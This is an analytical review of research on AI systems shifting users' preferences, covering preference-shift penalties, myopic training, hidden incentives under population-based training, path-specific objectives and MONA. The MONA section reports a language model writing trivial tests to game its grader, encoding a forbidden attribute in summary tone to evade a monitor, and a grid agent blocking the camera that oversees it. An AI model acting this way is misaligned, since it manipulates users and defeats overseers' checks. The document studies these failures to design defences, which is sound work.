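Nobody can observe real preferences, so the researchers tested the method on simulated users whose preferences they knew. They represented preferences and items as directions on a circle, and an item suited a user if the two directions were close. All the users started near 130°. In two attractor regions, around 80° and 270°, users picked what they liked more reliably and so got more value from their feeds. This effect was stronger at 270° (β = 4) than at 80° (β = 1). Users also tended to adopt preferences that they expected their feed to satisfy, and they expected future feeds to contain even more of whatever dominated the present one. The logs consisted of 10,000 trajectories of 10 steps each, with 7,500 used for training and 2,500 for checking the predictions.

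With random recommendations, preferences stayed fairly spread out but drifted towards 80°. A recommender trained for long-run engagement shifted users' preferences away from their starting point and concentrated them at the other attractor. A myopic one did the same to a lesser degree.

The researchers then trained recommenders with and without the penalty. At first they used the true rules of preference change for both training and evaluation, so that errors in the learned user model could not affect the comparison. These are the totals per trajectory, averaged over 1,000 trajectories:

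| Whose preferences score the chosen items | Engagement only, myopic | Engagement only, long horizon | Penalised, myopic | Penalised, long horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum, as published | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

With a long horizon, the penalty cut engagement from 7.49 to 5.28 and raised the summed score from 6.33 to 16.05. The unpenalised recommender's baseline scores were low because it had led people to enjoy things they would originally have disliked. For example, an item at 270° is 140° away from a user who started at 130°, so its value by that user's initial preferences is cos 140°, or −0.77.

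Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it is about 30%, a loss few companies would consider small. Compared with a myopic recommender, which is the traditional kind, the penalised long-horizon recommender loses only about 8%. The researchers also concede that they designed the simulation so that a recommender would act on its incentive to shift preferences, and real settings may not all be like that.

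### Why the summed score proves little

The penalised recommender was trained to maximise the summed score, so the score's rise to 16.05 shows that training worked, and that a recommender can satisfy all three sets of preferences fairly well at once. But users may not have been better off. Carroll and colleagues present the sum as a hedge between several imperfect definitions of value. It is a reasonable training objective, but testing the penalty requires a measure that wasn't used in training.

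The plots of users' preferences are better evidence because they show where those preferences ended up. Users of the penalised long-horizon recommender stayed closer to their initial and natural preferences, but this only shows agreement with those baselines.

Carroll and colleagues also call D a distance, but a true distance is never negative, and D can be. In their own results for the penalised long-horizon recommender, D relative to initial preferences is 5.28 − 6.21, or −0.93, because the chosen items suited users' initial preferences better than their present ones. A developer therefore cannot read D as the amount by which preferences changed.

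The second failure matters more. Suppose Ruth's two dimensions are music and politics. Her safe preferences are (0.6, −0.8), and the feed has moved her to (0.6, 0.8), which reverses her politics. If she now picks a song, (1, 0), its value is 0.6 under both sets of preferences, so D is zero. D measures shifts only through the items people pick, so it misses this one when she picks only songs. Her new politics will still affect what she does on other apps and how she votes.

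A developer could fix this by testing both sets of preferences on the same items. *Constructive Alignment* suggests something similar when preferences are hidden, comparing the choices that the two sets would produce in a fixed situation. For example, the developer could predict what Ruth would choose under each set of preferences from a standard set of 50 videos, some of them political, whether or not her feed ever shows them. The developer could then measure the difference between the two sets of predicted choices with an ordinary distance, which can't be negative.

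### How far to trust the learned user model

A real developer would not know the true rules of preference change and would have to rely on the learned model. To see how much this matters, Carroll and colleagues used the learned model to re-evaluate the long-horizon recommenders they had already evaluated with the true rules.

| Whose preferences score the chosen items | Engagement only: true | Engagement only: estimated | Penalised: true | Penalised: estimated |
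|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 7.49 | 5.58 | 5.28 | 5.42 |
| Initial | −0.08 | 1.28 | 6.21 | 5.57 |
| Natural | −1.09 | 2.05 | 4.57 | 3.88 |
| Sum, as published | 6.33 | 8.91 | 16.05 | 14.87 |

The model correctly ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one. But it rated the unpenalised recommender at 8.91 when the true value was 6.33, and it got the sign of both safety terms wrong. A developer who rejected any recommender with a negative safety score would have approved the unpenalised one.

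The model also underestimated how much the penalty would reduce engagement, predicting a loss of 0.16 when the true loss was 2.21. The developer would have found this out after release, and might then have been under pressure to remove the penalty.

The results were more encouraging when the researchers also used the learned model for training. A penalised recommender trained only on simulated users achieved a true score of 15.52, close to the 16.05 achieved by one trained with the true rules. Without the penalty, training on simulated users gave a true score of 3.36. So a flawed user model was good enough to train a much safer recommender, at least in this setting.

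Carroll and colleagues' claim that the estimates preserve the relative ordering of the recommenders holds for each comparison of a penalised recommender with an unpenalised one, but not for the comparison between the two penalised recommenders. The model gave 15.15 to the one trained on simulated users and 14.87 to the one trained with the true rules, although the second was actually better. Some reversals like this are to be expected, because a recommender trained against a model will tend to exploit the model's errors. It would be safer to evaluate a recommender with a separate user model, trained on different logs, and to trust only large differences.

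The logs were also unusually helpful. In half the trajectories, the logging policy picked slates at random from a fixed set. In the other half, it showed the random recommender's uniform slate 80% of the time and a randomly picked slate otherwise. So 40% of all slates were exactly what the random baseline would have shown, and none came from a recommender that was maximising engagement. A commercial platform is unlikely to have logs like these. Carroll and colleagues hope that real logs, collected under many different policies, would be varied enough, but a company that has always ranked videos by predicted clicks won't have that variety.

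### When the choice model is wrong

This method estimates preferences only through the choice model, so an error in that model can look like a preference shift. Suppose people click on the top item twice as often as the second one only because it is on top. If Maya likes cookery and cycling equally, a choice model that ignores position and sets β to 1 will give the top item a value ln 2, or 0.69, higher than the second. When the app moves cycling from second place to first, her estimated preference swings from 0.69 in favour of cookery to 0.69 in favour of cycling, and the method penalises this apparent shift even though her preferences haven't changed.

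Carroll and colleagues tested a milder error by training the network with a choice model that had the wrong values of β around the circle. The network's estimates of preferences remained nearly as good as those from exact calculation with the true rules. Larger errors worsened both these estimates, which nobody can check, and the network's predictions of choices. Because a developer can check the predictions, they can compare several choice models on held-out data and keep the one that predicts choices best.

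The researchers acknowledge that this check is limited because different preferences can produce exactly the same choices. In their formula, β and u appear only as a product, so doubling one and halving the other leaves the predicted choices unchanged. If Maya starts picking cycling videos more consistently, she may like them more, or she may have got better at telling from a thumbnail which videos are about cycling. This ambiguity did not arise in the simulation, where all preferences had the same strength and the formula supplied β. The check can also miss the position effect. If the old recommender always put cycling first, a developer could not use its logs to separate the effect of position from that of topic, unless they had shuffled the order for some users.

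People may also click strategically. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who notice that a feed is changing their opinions and respond by clicking less and eventually not at all. This reduces their drift in the long run, but they miss content they would have enjoyed. A choice model that treated fewer clicks as weaker interest would be wrong about these users. The simulated users in the 2022 study couldn't respond this way because they had to pick something from every slate. Carroll and colleagues note that a developer could add a "none of these" option to each slate, which seems essential for any real product.

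Using evidence besides clicks would help. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) gives the example of Meta asking people how much time they would want to spend on Facebook next month and having its recommenders take the answer into account. Such answers could also help check the network. If it infers that Maya's preferred evening is three hours of cycling videos, but she says she would like to spend 20 minutes, then either the choice model is wrong or her choices don't reveal what she wants.

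### Conservatism and the choice of weights

With either baseline, the penalty applies to Leo's new enjoyment of maths. Carroll and colleagues accept such mistakes. They list some shifts that they trust and penalise the rest, including some that are safe, because they don't claim to know which shifts are good. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* warns that treating any significant change in preference as manipulation has significant drawbacks.

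How serious this is depends on how the developer uses D. If D only flags policies for review, a false alarm takes some of a reviewer's time, and the reviewer can see that Leo is happier. If D is part of the training objective, training removes the welcome change before anyone can look at it. Developers could reasonably use D for evaluation even when they wouldn't want to train on it.

For those who do train on it, the paper gives no rule for setting the weights, but the published totals allow a rough calculation. Let w be the weight on each of the two baseline terms, with present preferences at 1. By the true figures, the unpenalised long-horizon recommender scores 7.49 − 1.17w and the penalised one scores 5.28 + 10.78w, so the penalised one scores higher if w is above about 0.18. The experiment used a weight of 1, so the penalised recommender's higher score doesn't depend on the weights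 being exactly equal.

The learned user model gives a very different threshold. Its estimates are 5.58 + 3.33w and 5.42 + 9.45w, which puts the penalised recommender ahead once w is above about 0.03. A developer who chose a weight of 0.1 on this evidence would expect the objective to favour the safer recommender by 6.37 to 5.91. In reality it would favour the unpenalised one by 7.37 to 6.36. The ranking that the model got right at equal weights is wrong at this one. (The calculation compares two fixed recommenders, and training at a different weight would produce others.)

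Settling on a weight in advance therefore seems unwise. The developer could train recommenders at several weights, forecast the preferences each would produce, and show reviewers the forecasts together with the loss of engagement. Raising ν₁ keeps people's preferences close to where they started, while raising ν₂ lets them change as they would with random items, so a product that people use for years should probably rely more on ν₂.

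No fixed weight rules out a large shift, because a large enough gain can outweigh the penalty. In the worked example, suppose the app turns Maya into a cycling fanatic with preferences of (0, 3). A cycling video is now worth 3 to her, and the score is 3 + 0 + 0.6 = 3.6, which beats the 2.8 for natural change. Any cycling preference stronger than 2.2 would also beat it. This couldn't happen in the simulation, where all preferences had the same strength, but real tastes can grow stronger.

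### Later penalties and constraints

The influence budget and cap in *Constructive Alignment* avoid this problem because no amount of enjoyment for Maya can make up for exceeding them. The developer still has to predict the shift, though, and if a learned model underestimates it, the policy will pass the check. The proposal includes no experiments, so nobody knows how often this would happen or how much useful behaviour the limits would exclude.

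For cases where the rules of opinion change are known, control theorists have worked out what can go wrong with the weights on a recommender's rewards and penalties. *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026) models people whose opinions respond to their neighbours, their inner beliefs and what a recommender shows them. The recommender's objective rewards recommendations that match people's opinions. It penalises extreme opinions, opinions that differ from where they would have settled without the recommender, strong recommendations, and treating neighbours differently.

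With one person and one topic, the condition on the weights is easy to derive. Let x be the opinion, with 0 as neutral, and r the recommendation. Leaving out terms that matter less as x grows, the cost at each moment is

(d + p)x² − e·x·r + k·r²

where d is the weight on deviation, p on extremity, e on engagement and k on strong recommendations. For a given opinion, the cheapest recommendation is r = ex/2k, which brings the cost to (d + p − e²/4k)x². If the bracket is negative, the cost keeps falling as the opinion becomes more extreme. The developer can avoid this by making d + p larger than e²/4k. With k = 1, an engagement weight of 2 requires d + p to exceed 1, and an engagement weight of 4 requires it to exceed 4. So doubling the reward for engagement means quadrupling the protection.

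Mariano and Frasca prove a version of this condition for whole networks. When it holds, a unique best policy exists and opinions settle. When engagement is over-rewarded, there may be no best policy, and opinions can grow without limit. This gives more guidance on weights than the 2022 paper does, but a stable outcome may still be a bad one. For instance, the penalty on extremity applies even to people who would have held strong views anyway. If d and p are equal and the other terms are ignored, the total penalty is lowest when everyone holds their opinions half as strongly as they would without the recommender, which some people would like and others would call manipulation.

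*Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026), a follow-up paper, keeps the penalty on deviation and addresses a practical obstacle, which is that the best policy may require everyone's opinions to choose a recommendation for any one person. It presents policies that use only part of this information, and its numerical examples on a social network show how performance trades off against the amount of information each recommendation uses. Both papers assume rules for how opinions change, whereas the 2022 method learned them.

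*Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization* (2024) requires less information, because its recommender uses only click data, without a known model of how opinions change. The recommender balances the click rate against a penalty on extreme opinions. The method assumes that opinions settle before each new round of recommendations, which is implausible for a feed that updates several times a day. Because the penalty applies to extremity and not change, it also wouldn't discourage moving a person from one moderate view to the opposite moderate view.

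### The closest thing to a test on real data

*Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to real data. Three of its six authors were at Meta. The paper's recommender never shows harmful items, but users who reject its suggestions may find harmful items elsewhere. The objective is the probability of a click minus λ times the probability that the user ends up with a harmful item.

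If preferences never change, this penalty has no effect on the recommender. Let p be the probability of a click and h the fixed share of harmful items among the things people find for themselves. The objective is p − λ(1 − p)h, which always rises with p. The best policy is therefore to maximise clicks, whatever the value of λ, just as it would be without the penalty.

Once recommendations change tastes, they also change h, and the penalty starts to matter. Chee and colleagues show that a natural way of handling this can end up arbitrarily far from the best policy. The method works out where the current policy would lead a user's tastes, picks the best policy for those tastes, and repeats. It can fail because each round treats tastes as fixed and so ignores λ. Developers who retrain on fresh data and assume that this accounts for changing preferences are doing something very similar.

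Their own method accounts for how a change of policy would alter the user's eventual tastes. They tested it with film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, using 100 films and 100 users in each of five genres, and counted a film as harmful if the IMDB parental guide rated it "severe" in any category. For science fiction, a recommender that treated tastes as fixed got clicks 74.9% of the time and led to harmful choices 5.4% of the time. The new method raised clicks to 81.2% and lowered harmful choices to 3.7%. It did better on both measures in four of the five genres. In fantasy, the repeated procedure that can fail in theory matched its rate of harm and got slightly more clicks.

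These results suggest that preventing harm needn't always reduce engagement, but they don't test a preference-shift penalty. The method works by steering people's tastes towards films unlike the harmful ones, without limiting how far they shift. Because "severe" can refer to profanity alone, the method would also steer adults away from films with strong language. The changes in taste were also simulated. The ratings supplied the users' starting tastes and the descriptions of the films, but the researchers assumed the rule by which watching a film changes a person's tastes. They explain that existing data can't show how someone would have reacted to films they were never offered.

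As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a test of a preference-shift penalty on real users, though companies may have run private tests. Carroll and colleagues designed their method to be able to learn from real logs, but the logs they used came from simulated people.

Most platforms have changed their recommender at some point, so a company could first test its user model on past data, without exposing anyone to a new recommender. It could train the model only on logs from before such a change, simulate the recommender that replaced the old one, and compare the predicted choices with those people went on to make. It should compare choices made several months after the change, because a model that ignored preference change might still do well in the first week. A model that failed this test would not be a sound basis for penalising preference shifts. Passing would show that the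 model can predict behaviour under a new recommender, but the developer would still be relying on the choice model to infer what people had come to prefer.

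## Keeping a system from using influence as a means

A preference-shift penalty reduces a system's reward for influencing people, so a system can still do best by influencing them when the gain exceeds the penalty. Other methods try to arrange training so that influence doesn't increase the system's reward. The simplest is to shorten the horizon over which the system maximizes reward, so that a recommender isn't rewarded for cultivating tastes that would only benefit it later.

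Researchers have disagreed about whether making a system myopic keeps it from using influence as a means. Some recommended it, while others gave examples of influence that increases reward within a single step. YouTube explored longer horizons, partly to avoid clickbait. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views in their 2024 paper on DR-MDPs by separating three effects of the horizon.

### What the horizon changes

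The horizon limits which kinds of influence are possible. If it takes ten steps to change someone's mind, a system with a horizon of five can't carry out the whole plan during training, so it can't learn that the plan works. Influence that takes fewer steps is still possible.

The horizon also determines whether influencing a user increases total clicks. In Evans and Kasirzadeh's simulation, the strong left user clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones. Showing this user one right-wing article instead of a left-wing one loses an average of 0.3 clicks immediately, but it raises the click rate on later left-wing articles to 42.2% on average, a gain of 0.022 clicks per article. The recommender needs 14 more articles to recover the loss, so influencing the user increases total clicks only if the horizon is at least 15 steps.

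Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for what they call a 2-reward DR-MDP. The person starts in an uninfluenced cognitive state θ_N, and one particular action, available in some situation the system can reach, moves them to an influenced state θ_I for good. Nothing happens by chance. Write r̄(π, s, θ) for the average real-time reward per step that policy π earns in the long run, starting from situation s and cognitive state θ. Let s₀ be the starting situation, s_I the situation just after the influence, and Π_N the set of policies that never influence the person. Theorem 1 states that if some policy π satisfies

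r̄(π, s_I, θ_I) − max over π′ in Π_N of r̄(π′, s₀, θ_N) > ε

for a positive margin ε, then the real-time objective has an influence incentive once the horizon H is long enough. In words, if the influenced person will give even slightly higher scores on average, then a long enough horizon makes it worth influencing them, whatever that costs at first. If influence costs 50 points once and then gains 0.1 points per step, for example, it pays after 500 steps.

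The theorem covers a narrow case, since real people have more than two states of mind and can often change back. It doesn't apply to Bob's example, because he can change back too. It also doesn't give a safe horizon for any particular product.

The third effect works in the opposite direction, because a system with a short horizon can fail to account for the later bad effects of its influence. In the clickbait example, a recommender chooses between news and clickbait, and showing clickbait soon loses it the user's trust. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trusting user scores clickbait at 10 and news at 6, and that after seeing any clickbait she scores news at 3 and clickbait lower still. With a horizon of one, the recommender shows clickbait because 10 is more than 6, and so changes the user's state of mind for the worse without any long-term plan.

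With a horizon of two steps, showing news and then clickbait earns 16, while the reverse order earns 13, so the recommender starts with news. Over any longer horizon, the best plan is to show news until the last step and then clickbait, since nothing after that step counts. A recommender that replans before every item never reaches the last step of its plan, so it keeps showing news. A recommender trained on sessions of fixed length might well learn to end each session with clickbait.

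Myopia has other problems. A myopic system would leave Bob alone in his natural state, but if he were already a conspiracy theorist, it would keep him one. It would also encourage Derek to become a poet, which a long-horizon assistant with the same real-time reward would not do. Carroll and colleagues construct cases where influence is optimal for the system at medium horizons but not at short or long ones, so an assessor who tested only the two extremes would miss it.

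A short horizon seems most useful when influence is slow and reduces reward at first, as in the political news simulation. It is least useful when influence is immediately rewarding, as with clickbait or flattery.

### How an outer training loop can undo myopia

A short horizon helps only if the system is actually myopic, and a developer can lose this property without changing the objective. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) demonstrated this with very small experiments in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*.

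*Auto-induced distributional shift* is a change in a system's input data that the system itself causes. A recommender can cause it by changing what its users want or who its users are, for instance by driving away people whose clicks are hard to predict. Such a shift can be welcome, as when a collision alarm reduces collisions. An incentive to cause a shift is *present* if the shift would improve the system's performance. The incentive is *revealed* if a learner with unlimited capacity and training would learn to act on it more often than chance, and *hidden* if it would not.

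The researchers propose "unit tests" to check whether a training method keeps such incentives hidden. In one of them, a learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for cooperating now | Reward for defecting now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | 1/2 |
| Defected | −1 | −1/2 |

Defecting always earns half a point more now but lowers the reward at the next step by a full point. A learner that always cooperates therefore averages 0, and one that always defects averages −1/2. Cooperation here stands for the behaviour the designers want to prevent, which is giving up reward now to bring about a more rewarding state later. A myopic learner should defect, so a learner that mostly cooperates fails the test.

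Ordinary myopic learners almost always passed the test. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that tunes settings such as the learning rate. It trains several learners in parallel. Every T steps, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly adjusts the learning rates. Each learner was still myopic and the rewards were the same, but large populations often failed.

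This happens because the outer loop ranks learners by their reward on the last step of each interval. As the table shows, a learner that has been cooperating all along gets 0 on that step, while one that has been defecting gets −1/2, so the outer loop copies the cooperator. Failures were more common with shorter intervals, which give the outer loop more chances to select, and with larger populations, which are more likely to contain an unusual learner worth copying.

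Q-learning, the method from the political news simulation, can fail even without an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues tested it with no weight on future rewards, and in three of five runs it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. If both previous moves were equally common, defecting would average a reward of 0 and cooperating −1/2. But the learner tends to repeat its last move, so it mostly sees the reward for cooperating after it has just cooperated, and the reward for defecting after it has just defected. The two moves can therefore appear about equally good.

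A second unit test is closer to Russell's worry about systems making users more predictable. A learner predicts two random numbers, and the best prediction for each is 0. If it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, it adds at least 0.25 to its expected squared error now, but the first number becomes perfectly predictable at the next step. Again, ordinary learners made the best prediction for the current step, while large populations under the outer loop often accepted more error now to make the next step easier to predict.

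Given these results, an assessor can't establish that a system is myopic by reading the horizon in its configuration. Ordinary product decisions could also act as an outer loop. Suppose a company runs several myopic versions of a recommender on separate groups of users for three months and keeps whichever gets the most clicks in the last week. The company may then select a version that happened to cultivate tastes that lead to more clicks, even though no version had an incentive to do so.

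### The recommender experiment and context swapping

Krueger and colleagues next simulated a news recommender. At each step, one user arrives, and the recommender predicts which type of article they will click and puts it at the top. The user's interest in that type of article then always rises. Their loyalty, which determines how often users of their type return, rises or falls depending on how interested they were. Every 10 steps, the outer loop selects among 20 recommenders based on their accuracy.

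Across 20 trials, recommenders trained with the outer loop became accurate sooner than those trained without it. They also changed users' interests more and faster, and changed the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user remained.

A more accurate recommender might cause more drift just because it repeatedly shows people their favourite topics, so the researchers also compared equally accurate recommenders. Below 60% accuracy, those with the outer loop caused less drift than the others, and above 60% they caused more. This suggests that only fairly strong recommenders could exploit the revealed incentive. The simulation can't show how large the effect would be in a real product, because its designers built in the rule that interests rise with exposure.

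Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called *context swapping*. The developer runs as many copies of the environment as there are learners and moves every learner to a different copy after each step. A learner that cooperates then makes the next step better for whichever learner takes its place. Its own reward depends on what the previous learner in its new copy did, so cooperating no longer gives it an advantage in the outer loop's ranking.

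In both unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of ordinary learners. It worked less well for small populations with short intervals. With 10 learners and selection after every step, cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time. It didn't work in the recommender simulation. A later study with the same simulation, discussed below, found that swapping slowed learning at first, which reduced drift, but eventually made the recommenders more accurate and increased drift.

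Swapping would also be hard to do with real users. The method assumes that the copies are similar and don't influence one another, but groups of users differ and talk to each other. And if Maya got a different recommender every day, none would benefit from changing her tastes, but they also couldn't learn those tastes well unless they shared her history.

### Cutting the path through preferences

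Both methods described so far limit everything a system can gain from the future, including the loyalty it earns through good service. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a more selective approach, in which the system can still plan ahead but gets no credit for reward it obtains by changing people's preferences.

They call part of a system's surroundings *delicate* if it is both subtle, meaning designers can't easily write down a reward for it, and manipulable, meaning deliberate attempts to change it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are an example. It would be difficult, and perhaps wrong, to write a reward function that ranked them, and a system that set out to change them could do a lot of damage.

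The method starts with a *causal influence diagram*, which shows a decision problem as points joined by arrows from causes to effects. Some points stand for the system's decisions, some for its rewards, and the rest for other relevant factors. In a diagram for Maya's app, one path runs directly from a recommendation to a click, because she clicks on videos she already likes. Another runs from the recommendation through her later preferences to later clicks.

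A system has an *instrumental control incentive* over something if it could change its total reward by setting that thing independently. Such an incentive is possible in a diagram exactly when a path runs from the decision, through that thing, to the reward. This narrower sense of "incentive" excludes side effects. The developer removes the incentive by cutting the arrows from the system's actions to preferences.

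Nobody can remove the influence of a system's actions on preferences in the world, so the training objective leaves it out. Let a be an action, ā a default action, and Z_a the course that preferences would take after a. Ordinary training looks for the action that maximizes the expected value of U(a, Z_a), where U is the total reward. A *path-specific objective* uses U(a, Z_ā) instead, which scores the action as if preferences had developed as they would have after the default action.

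The developer must estimate Z_ā, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways. The most principled is to simulate preferences under a trusted policy, such as random recommendations. The developer can also assume a rule for how preferences usually develop, or hold them fixed. The estimate must not depend on what the system does, or the system will again have an incentive to influence preferences.

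For the strong left user with 23 recommendations to go, showing eight right-wing articles first earned about 10 clicks, compared with 9.2 for showing only left-wing ones. If the objective holds the user's preferences fixed, the 15 left-wing articles that follow count at the original 40% click rate, so the manipulative plan scores 0.8 + 15 × 0.4 = 6.8, while the honest plan still scores 9.2.

### The person on the path

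An example in the 2022 paper shows how this differs from a penalty. An agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route takes too long and earns a reward of 1. The short route earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent could knock them into the river.

An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short way, for a reward of 10. A penalty prevents this only if it exceeds 9, because otherwise barging still earns more than the long way. A designer could easily set a large enough penalty in this example, but it is much harder to know how large the penalty for changing someone's politics should be.

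A path-specific objective that holds the person's position fixed makes the agent evaluate the short way as if the person were still standing there, without anyone having to decide how bad barging is. Barging then gains nothing, so the agent takes the long way and earns 1.

The agent does respond to changes it wasn't aiming for. Farquhar and colleagues also tested an agent that acts at random 10% of the time, so it sometimes pushes the person in by accident. After that, it takes the short way, because the person is no longer on it. This agent averages 1.43 by the ordinary reward, and 0.9 with an 11-point penalty for each push.

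A path-specific objective is useful when preferences change for good reasons. A system that maximises initial reward has an incentive to resist such changes, while one with a path-specific objective can adapt to them if the developer updates the preferences it holds fixed. Krueger and colleagues make a similar point about hiding incentives, arguing that having no incentive to change people's preferences is often better than having an incentive to preserve them, because people should be free to change their minds in response to good arguments.

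This approach also works better than a penalty for Leo's tutoring program. The program can teach him maths well without losing score if he comes to enjoy the subject. But his enjoyment doesn't raise the score either, so the program has no incentive to make lessons enjoyable unless that also helps him learn. This lack of credit is a serious drawback for Charlie's therapy chatbot, because its purpose is to change how he thinks.

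### Drift that nobody aimed at

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, with ten types of user and ten types of article. They treated users' interests as delicate, but not their loyalty, because in their view a recommender may earn loyalty by giving good service. The outer loop ranked the recommenders by scores calculated from imputed interests instead of the interests the recommenders had produced.

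All three ways of imputing interests slowed the drift by similar amounts on average over 100 runs, though simulating a random recommender worked slightly better than the other two. With the incentive removed, accuracy in this simulation remained comparable, loyalty changed about as fast as before, and training took less than 15% longer.

Interests still drifted. In this simulation people always become more interested in what they see, so even random recommendations caused some drift. An accurate recommender causes more, because it shows people the same topics more often. The path-specific objective removes the reward for moving Maya towards cycling, but if the app correctly predicts that she likes cycling, it will still show her cycling videos and strengthen that interest.

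The method therefore makes a system safe only if the delicate state is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box that comes apart if someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already withstand pressure from many directions. But they also note that the content that most interests someone, given their present views, might happen to radicalise them.

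A developer can show that a system is unstable by finding one harmful case, but there is no accepted way to prove that it is stable. Carroll and colleagues doubt that many real settings are stable, so they count side effects as influence. Their doubt seems reasonable for recommenders, because people readily come to like what they see often.

To use the path-specific objective, the developer also needs a causal diagram that separates preferences from everything else, and some way to observe or infer those preferences. Someone must decide what counts as delicate. If the developer protects Ruth's political opinions but not her sense of what is extreme, the system can still gain by changing her sense of what is extreme.

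Even a perfect experiment on users couldn't measure the objective over more than one step, because that would require a person who received a recommendation but whose later preferences developed as if they hadn't. A developer can calculate the objective in a simulation or estimate it with further assumptions. A poor estimate would make the recommendations worse, but it would still remove the incentive because it wouldn't depend on the system's actions.

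Finally, the objective has the same problems as the preferences it imputes. Carroll and colleagues consider it similar to natural-shifts reward, so it can fail Derek in the same way. If a developer holds Bob's preferences fixed after he has become a conspiracy theorist, the result is lock-in.

### Myopic training of language models

Language models that work through a task in several steps can have a related problem, because an early step can change how later ones are scored. In *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a method that combines a short horizon with the judgement of someone who looks further ahead.

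Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action a in situation s to maximise r(s, a) plus the rewards expected later. MONA maximises

r(s, a) + A(s, a)

where A is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer, who could be a person or another model, makes this estimate without seeing what the action led to. A therapy chatbot trained this way would get credit for a reply if a reviewer expected it to help Charlie in the long run. It would get no credit for Charlie's satisfaction in later conversations, and so no reward for making him easier to satisfy.

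The researchers prove that a system trained this way has an incentive to control only the current situation and scores, while an ordinary system also has an incentive to control later ones. They also tested the method in three settings, two of which used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model.

In the first, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A grader checked whether the tests were correct but not whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that made the second step easy. Its measured reward rose, but its code did badly on separate high-quality tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the code was better. Both versions received exactly the same scores for each step, and only the horizon differed. (The researchers had prompted the model to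 be a "bad programmer" so that training had something to improve, which makes the setting rather artificial.)

In the second, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

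The third setting was a simple grid world in which an agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the task once it detected the box going in. With a long horizon, the agent learned to block the camera with one box so it could score twice. With a horizon of one step and accurate estimates from the overseer, it pushed in a single box as intended. When the researchers made these estimates less accurate, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to perform well, but it could still do so without blocking the camera.

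In the first experiment, the model learned to weaken the standard by which it would later be judged, much as a system can gain by making its user easier to please. MONA prevented this in two-step tasks, which is encouraging. But none of the experiments involved a change in anyone's preferences, and they don't show that the method would work over months of conversation with a person.

The method fails if the approval depends on outcomes. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers based approval of each summary on the decision a separate, frozen model made after reading it. The model being trained soon learned to pass nationality to the frozen one through the summary's tone. By the same reasoning, scoring the therapy chatbot's replies by simulating Charlie's later satisfaction would probably bring back the incentive to change him.

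MONA also can't prevent manipulation within a single step, and Farquhar and colleagues give sycophancy as an example. If a flattering reply wins the reviewer's approval, training will still reward it. In 2025, Liang and colleagues proposed reducing sycophancy by showing raters the simulated outcomes of an answer before they score it. That may help raters see through flattery, but it makes approval depend on outcomes, which allowed the loan model to cheat. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to keep outcomes out of approval and deal with sycophancy by other means.

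The developer also has to decide how much counts as one step. A reviewer can judge a single reply fairly easily. But if a step is a whole conversation, the chatbot can spend 40 replies wearing down Charlie's doubts, and the method treats them all as one action. The researchers advise using the largest step that the reviewer can evaluate accurately.

The system may also perform worse, because it won't learn good strategies that its overseer doesn't recognise in advance. The researchers' example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought the move was a mistake and later called it brilliant. In January 2025, the researchers thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first.

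### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What it assumes | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference-shift penalty | A model that predicts preferences, a safe baseline and suitable weights | Some engagement, and welcome changes such as Leo's | Influence that gains more than the penalty, and shifts that don't affect the items people pick |
| Short horizon | Influence takes longer to pay than the horizon allows, and no outer loop rewards later results | Benefits that take time, including the trust lost through clickbait | Influence that pays at once, and side effects |
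| Short horizon with approval (MONA) | An overseer who can judge each step without seeing its outcome | Good strategies that the overseer doesn't recognise | Manipulation within a step, including manipulation of the overseer |
| Path-specific objective | A causal model that isolates preferences, and an estimate of how they would otherwise develop | Reward gained through influence, including influence the person wants | Side effects, and anything the developer didn't treat as delicate |

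For the strong left user, all of these methods can work. A myopic recommender shows left-wing articles because they get the most clicks now. A reviewer would presumably see no point in showing eight articles the user dislikes, and the path-specific objective gives that manipulative plan a score of 6.8, against 9.2 for the honest one. A penalty works only if its weight, w, is above about a third. If clicks by present preferences count fully and clicks by initial preferences count with weight w, the manipulative plan scores 10 + 6.8w and the honest one 9.2 + 9.2w.

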